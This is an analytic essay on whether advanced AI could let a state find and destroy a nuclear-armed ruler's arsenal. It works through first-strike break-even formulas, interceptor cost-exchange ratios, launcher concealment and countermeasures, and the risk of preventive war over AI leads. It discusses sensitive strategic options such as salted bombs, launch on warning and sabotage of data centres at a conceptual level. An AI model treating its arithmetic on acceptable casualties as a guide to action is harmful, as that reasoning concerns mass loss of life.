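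AI could also help the ruler do the falsifying. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection. Geist also argues that some of the attacker's problems are too complex for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Even if Geist is wrong about this, the ruler is safe as long as his enemies cannot tell whether they have solved these problems.

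An attacker could gain some confidence in peacetime by spending months predicting where each launcher would be the next day, then checking. But accurate peacetime predictions would not show that it could still locate the launchers after any changes the ruler might make in a crisis.

Leaders have also held back for moral and political reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they did not want another war. The likely death toll is another reason for restraint. Pimpale cites a 1986 study which estimated that an attack on American silos with half-megaton bombs would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. He thinks AI could make missiles accurate enough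 to destroy a silo with a 0.3-kiloton warhead, which might keep deaths in the tens of thousands. That would weaken one reason for restraint, but a leader would be no surer of having found every weapon.

### When a doubtful strike looks better than waiting

*Strategic Preemption* gives a formula for how much disarming an opponent has to be worth before a first strike pays. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the chance that the strike destroys the whole arsenal, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* the cost of mounting it. The strike pays if its value is greater than

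(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

If we ignore *I* and assume that retaliation would kill a million people, disarming the ruler has to be worth about 10,000 lives to an attacker with a 99 percent chance of success. It has to be worth about 111,000 lives if the chance is 90 percent, and a million if it is 50 percent.

The formula treats waiting as safe. An attacker may instead think that the ruler will fire sooner or later anyway. If *q* is the chance it gives to that, it should subtract the danger of waiting:

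(*I* + (1 − π − *q*) × *D*) ÷ π

With a 90 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance (*q*) that the ruler will fire anyway, the required value falls from 111,000 lives to about 56,000. If *q* is 10 percent, the required value is zero because striking and waiting are equally dangerous. Any benefit from removing the ruler then favours a strike.

Winter-Levy describes a disagreement about whether an attacker gains much by destroying most of an arsenal. Most academics think a strike that leaves even a tenth of a large arsenal is pointless, because the surviving weapons would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20.

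The two schools can lead to opposite advice about the same ruler. Suppose he has 60 weapons, 5 percent of them would survive a strike, and he would certainly fire those that did. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance he will fire all 60 if his enemies leave him alone, and that each one he fires destroys a city.

| Choice | Chance of losing at least one city | Average number of cities lost |
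|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 95% | 3 |
| Wait | 20% | 12 |

A leader who mainly wants to avoid losing any city will wait, but one who wants to minimize the average number of cities lost will attack. A 20 percent chance would be far too high an estimate for an ordinary year, but a leader might well believe it during a crisis.

### Measures and countermeasures

The ruler can respond to each new way of finding his weapons, and his enemies can respond in turn. Pimpale sketches how this might go for mobile launchers. First the attacker watches the roads with radar and optical satellites. The ruler covers remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric, which takes weeks or months. The attacker then launches satellites that detect engine exhaust seeping through the fabric, so the ruler has to seal and ventilate the covered roads or switch to electric launchers. He ends up with something like the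 expensive protected tracks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s, and he loses the main advantage of mobile launchers, their ability to hide cheaply on ordinary roads.

An attacker has to decide whether to reveal its progress to the ruler. Pimpale notes that a secret capability gives the ruler no reason to improve his defences, but also cannot frighten him into surrender. A public one might make him surrender without a war, or might lead him to fix the weakness in his defences.

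Everyone would notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit, but Winter-Levy says that a state could rapidly get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without its rivals finding out. A ruler could therefore lose much of his protection overnight because of a software update abroad, and go on behaving as if he still had it.

### The price of one more missile

Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio to judge which side can afford to continue an arms race. It compares the price of one more weapon with what the other side has to spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten dollars for every dollar the missile's owner spends. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender has to spend only ten cents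 per dollar.

This example needs the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from cheaper intellectual work alone. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent, and building and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything except building and launching free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold fall, building and launching would also have to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper, and for a hundredfold fall, 97 or 98 percent cheaper.

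Production costs include some work that AI could do, such as manufacturing engineering and the research that suppliers charge for in the price of their components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But technicians still have to weld and assemble the hardware, and easier design does not make metal or propellant cheaper.

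By Pimpale's figures, an American ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million and its silo another $21 million. He thinks AI could reduce the cost of the interceptor to about $3 million, but it would do little to reduce the cost of the silo, which is mostly manual labour and materials. The combined cost would therefore fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests grouping interceptors to share construction costs. If ten could share one $21 million site, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the site.

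Testing and construction also take time. Suppose an interceptor programme takes ten years, with six for design and paperwork and four for tests and building. If AI does the design and paperwork ten times as fast, the programme still takes 4.6 years. Pimpale accepts that progress would eventually depend on how fast people could run experiments. He also worries that mass production relies on unwritten practical knowledge, and he allows three to five years for building a missile defence.

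His argument is about great powers with similar budgets, and it matters less for a small dictatorship. If a poor ruler spent $1 billion on 1,000 missiles, the United States could afford $10 billion for interceptors even at today's unfavourable ratio. Such rulers have been protected because no amount of money could buy an interceptor certain to work or a satellite certain to find every launcher. Cheaper hardware helps an attacker mostly by letting it buy more sensors and make more attempts, but the attacker still can't be sure that no trick would defeat all of them.

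### Will AI end nuclear deterrence?

Fearon expects nuclear states to remain vulnerable to one another. He argues that a state without AGI still has many ways to restore its threat, including decoys, offline communications and bombs not delivered by missile. It can also choose its hiding places by tossing a coin, which no AI can predict. He thinks North Korea's weapons already make it quite secure against invasion by countries with vastly larger economies, provided enough of those weapons can survive an attack. A ruler's first 20 warheads may not meet that condition.

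Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the opposite in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), from his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and launchers, mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps even months, would be decisive.

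Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with 20 to 30 years' technological advantage destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But the coalition largely failed to find Iraq's mobile missiles, and that search is the part of the war most like disarming a nuclear ruler. He also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defences stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. If those had all carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. These examples show that better technology can crush an army, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find and stop every warhead.

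Goldstein and Salib take Aschenbrenner's forecast seriously but are not sure it is right. Nuclear weapons are a 1940s technology, and an AI cannot directly hack a bomb that isn't connected to a network. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much it could change the world, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these. It expresses doubt that any state could be certain enough to launch a disarming strike, even with a large technological lead. On this view, nuclear weapons give a state time. If it has its own strong AI, it can use that time to protect its arsenal, which gives it more time. A state without such AI falls further behind until its rivals can overwhelm or outlast it, as the United States outlasted the Soviet Union.

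The Soviet comparison is a poor guide to a one-person regime, though. The Soviet Union broke up because officials, soldiers and republics stopped supporting it, and a ruler with automated forces needs far less support. North Korea has also survived decades of falling further behind the South. A ruler with automated forces would probably last as long as he could supply them with chips and spare parts.

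These forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about speed. Winter-Levy identifies two important speeds: how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the first is faster, the threatened state goes through "windows of vulnerability". In the simple example below, the attacker regularly discovers a new way to disarm the ruler, can use it at once, and keeps it until the ruler finds a countermeasure.

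| The attacker finds a new method every | Ruler vulnerable if his answer takes 6 months | If it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12.5% of the time | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |

Fearon's forecast fits the top row. He stresses that building factories, training people and settling organisational quarrels delay the use of any new idea, which gives the other side time to respond. Aschenbrenner's forecast fits the bottom row, because he expects AI to speed up research and robots to speed up production.

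How quickly the defender can adapt depends on what it has to change. A ruler can put nets over a road in weeks, but replacing a submarine takes much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine, which has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031. The class will stay in service until late in the century.

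Fearon is probably right about the next few years, since even a brilliantly designed sensor or interceptor would have to be made in ordinary factories. If robots can build the factories too, his argument about delay becomes much weaker. His argument about testing would still hold, because the attacker could not rehearse the real strike.

### Two rulers

If a ruler with a few dozen warheads, weak AI and no powerful friends faces the state with the best AI in the world, his enemy's capabilities may improve faster than he can respond, and he may not find out that they have. He also has few weapons to lose. According to the forum essay, small nuclear powers are much easier to disarm than Russia or China, and easier to pressure economically because they depend more on imports.

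The ruler could still have some AI. Pimpale expects a country like Russia, with no real AI industry, to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. The gap is currently a matter of months. But downloading a model would not give him the chips to run a million copies of it, or test ranges and satellites. An ally could provide some of these, but it would then know a good deal about how he hides his weapons.

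A ruler who has seized the leading AI state inherits a large arsenal and has AI that can help protect it. The AI can look for weaknesses in his command system before foreign hackers do, improve his missile defences, and help him hide his launchers. Progress in AI therefore makes his arsenal safer, even though it threatens the isolated ruler's.

Superintelligence might also let the ruler threaten other countries' nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator who had it could impose his will on other countries as well as on his own. Such a ruler may be readier than a democratic leader to attempt a disarming strike. In a comment under the forum essay, its author argues that authoritarian governments need a smaller advantage before they attack, because they have fewer qualms about losing civilians. Automation makes this worse by removing the practical need to protect civilians. In the formula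 for a first strike, if a ruler minds losing his cities only a tenth as much, *D* is a tenth as large, and the gain needed to justify an attack shrinks by nearly the same proportion.

But he would face the same uncertainty as any other attacker. If he valued his own life more than his cities, his enemies could aim at his bunkers, and a single submarine that survived his attack might kill him. He could also lose his lead. Aschenbrenner warns that a rival could steal a trained AI system and use it to speed up its own research. After a coup, he would have plenty of resentful engineers who might help the rival.

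### Restoring the threat

The isolated ruler can try to win back his protection in several ways, and most of them make an accidental war more likely.

The ruler can build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, a ruler with 60 has only a 45 percent chance that any survive. He needs about 230 to raise that to 90 percent. Han estimates that North Korea makes enough material for 7 to 18 weapons a year, so adding the other 170 would take it between 9 and 24 years. Adding decoys would be much quicker. A larger arsenal also means more warheads to guard, and it may alarm neighbours who had accepted a small one.

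The ruler can disperse his launchers and keep them moving. Winter-Levy points out that faster driving causes more accidents, and that crews who use their radios less to avoid detection are harder to control. Delegating launch authority would carry similar risks, and a sole ruler has his own reasons to avoid it. Dispersal in a crisis is also dangerous because launchers leaving their tunnels look the same whether the ruler is hiding them or preparing to fire.

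Launch on warning would let the ruler fire his missiles before an attack destroyed them, but he might not have enough time. Pimpale says that a submarine's missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, and he estimates that leaders need more than 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply. A small state may also have no satellites to warn it. The ruler would be under pressure to let a machine decide, with the risk that a false alarm would trigger a launch.

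He could also threaten to use other weapons of mass destruction, such as a "salted" nuclear bomb, which contains a material like cobalt that makes the fallout more dangerous and longer-lasting. He could explode it on his own territory and let the wind carry the fallout, so missile defences could not stop it. Pimpale thinks the threat might deter even a state with much better AI. However, most of the fallout would land near the explosion. A bomb in North Korea would do far more harm to Koreans, and perhaps to people in China and Japan, than to Americans. A ruler who no longer needed his population might accept that, but his neighbours would have a strong reason to help remove him.

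Goldstein and Salib mention a threat to set off a hidden stockpile large enough to cause a nuclear winter. A small arsenal probably could not do this, especially in a remote place, because the cooling comes mainly from the smoke of burning cities. Biological weapons would be even harder to control than fallout. They could escape during development, spread to countries that had no quarrel with the ruler, and kill him too.

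All of these threats also lose value once his enemies prepare for them. A threat can deter them only if they know about it, so they can start stockpiling food and medicines or searching for the weapons as soon as he announces it.

### War before the capability exists

If a state fears that a rival will one day be able to disarm it, that fear can cause a war years before the rival gains the ability. The formula for a first strike was based on the assumption that a state with a secure arsenal could safely wait, but waiting no longer seems safe if the state's leaders expect the arsenal to become useless.

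A deal should be better for both sides than a war, but nobody could enforce the stronger side's promises, just as nobody can enforce the promises of a ruler who is building a bomb. According to Pimpale, the state with better AI would also demand a lot now, because it could expect better terms if it waited. An isolated dictator asked to give up his weapons would remember that Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program and was later overthrown with the help of foreign air strikes.

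A deliberate nuclear attack would still be a bad choice for the ruler. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his enemy will become able to disarm him within ten years, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use that ability. He has a 75 percent chance of surviving that danger if he waits, and hardly any if he starts a nuclear war. He is more likely to try to slow his enemy by sabotaging its AI, damaging its satellites or disrupting its chip supply.

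Such attacks would have to come early. Pimpale notes that once an enemy has trained its models, running them takes relatively little computing power, and destroying data centres mostly prevents it from training new models. Early attacks could still escalate. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and warning systems cannot determine whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead. The United States might mistake a conventional missile aimed at a data centre for a nuclear strike on its leaders.

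If a ruler seized the leading AI state, Russia, China and other nuclear powers might believe that they had only a few months to stop him. His first months in power could therefore be his most dangerous, even though he would have a working nuclear arsenal from the first day. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose argument Perry World House summarises, worry that a rival's approach to superintelligence could tempt a great power into a preventive strike. They propose "mutually-assured AI malfunction", under which states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI.

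Fearon argues that a reliable disarming strike is very unlikely, but two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume give reasons why the fear of one could be enough to start a war, even if the capability never exists. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

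Fearon thinks a planned attack in calm times is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. Suppose an attacker believes it has a 90 percent chance of disarming the ruler and normally sees only a 1 percent chance that he will fire first, so it waits. Then the ruler, afraid of being disarmed, sends his launchers out and prepares to launch on warning. The attacker now puts the chance that he will fire first at 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent risk that its own strike will fail. The ruler knows that his precautions may have this effect, so he has more reason to fire first.

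AI could make this worse by leaving leaders less time to find out whether they are wrong. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's systems could already speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. The Cold War powers took decades to develop procedures for managing such crises, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that nobody yet has equivalent procedures for AI more advanced than people.
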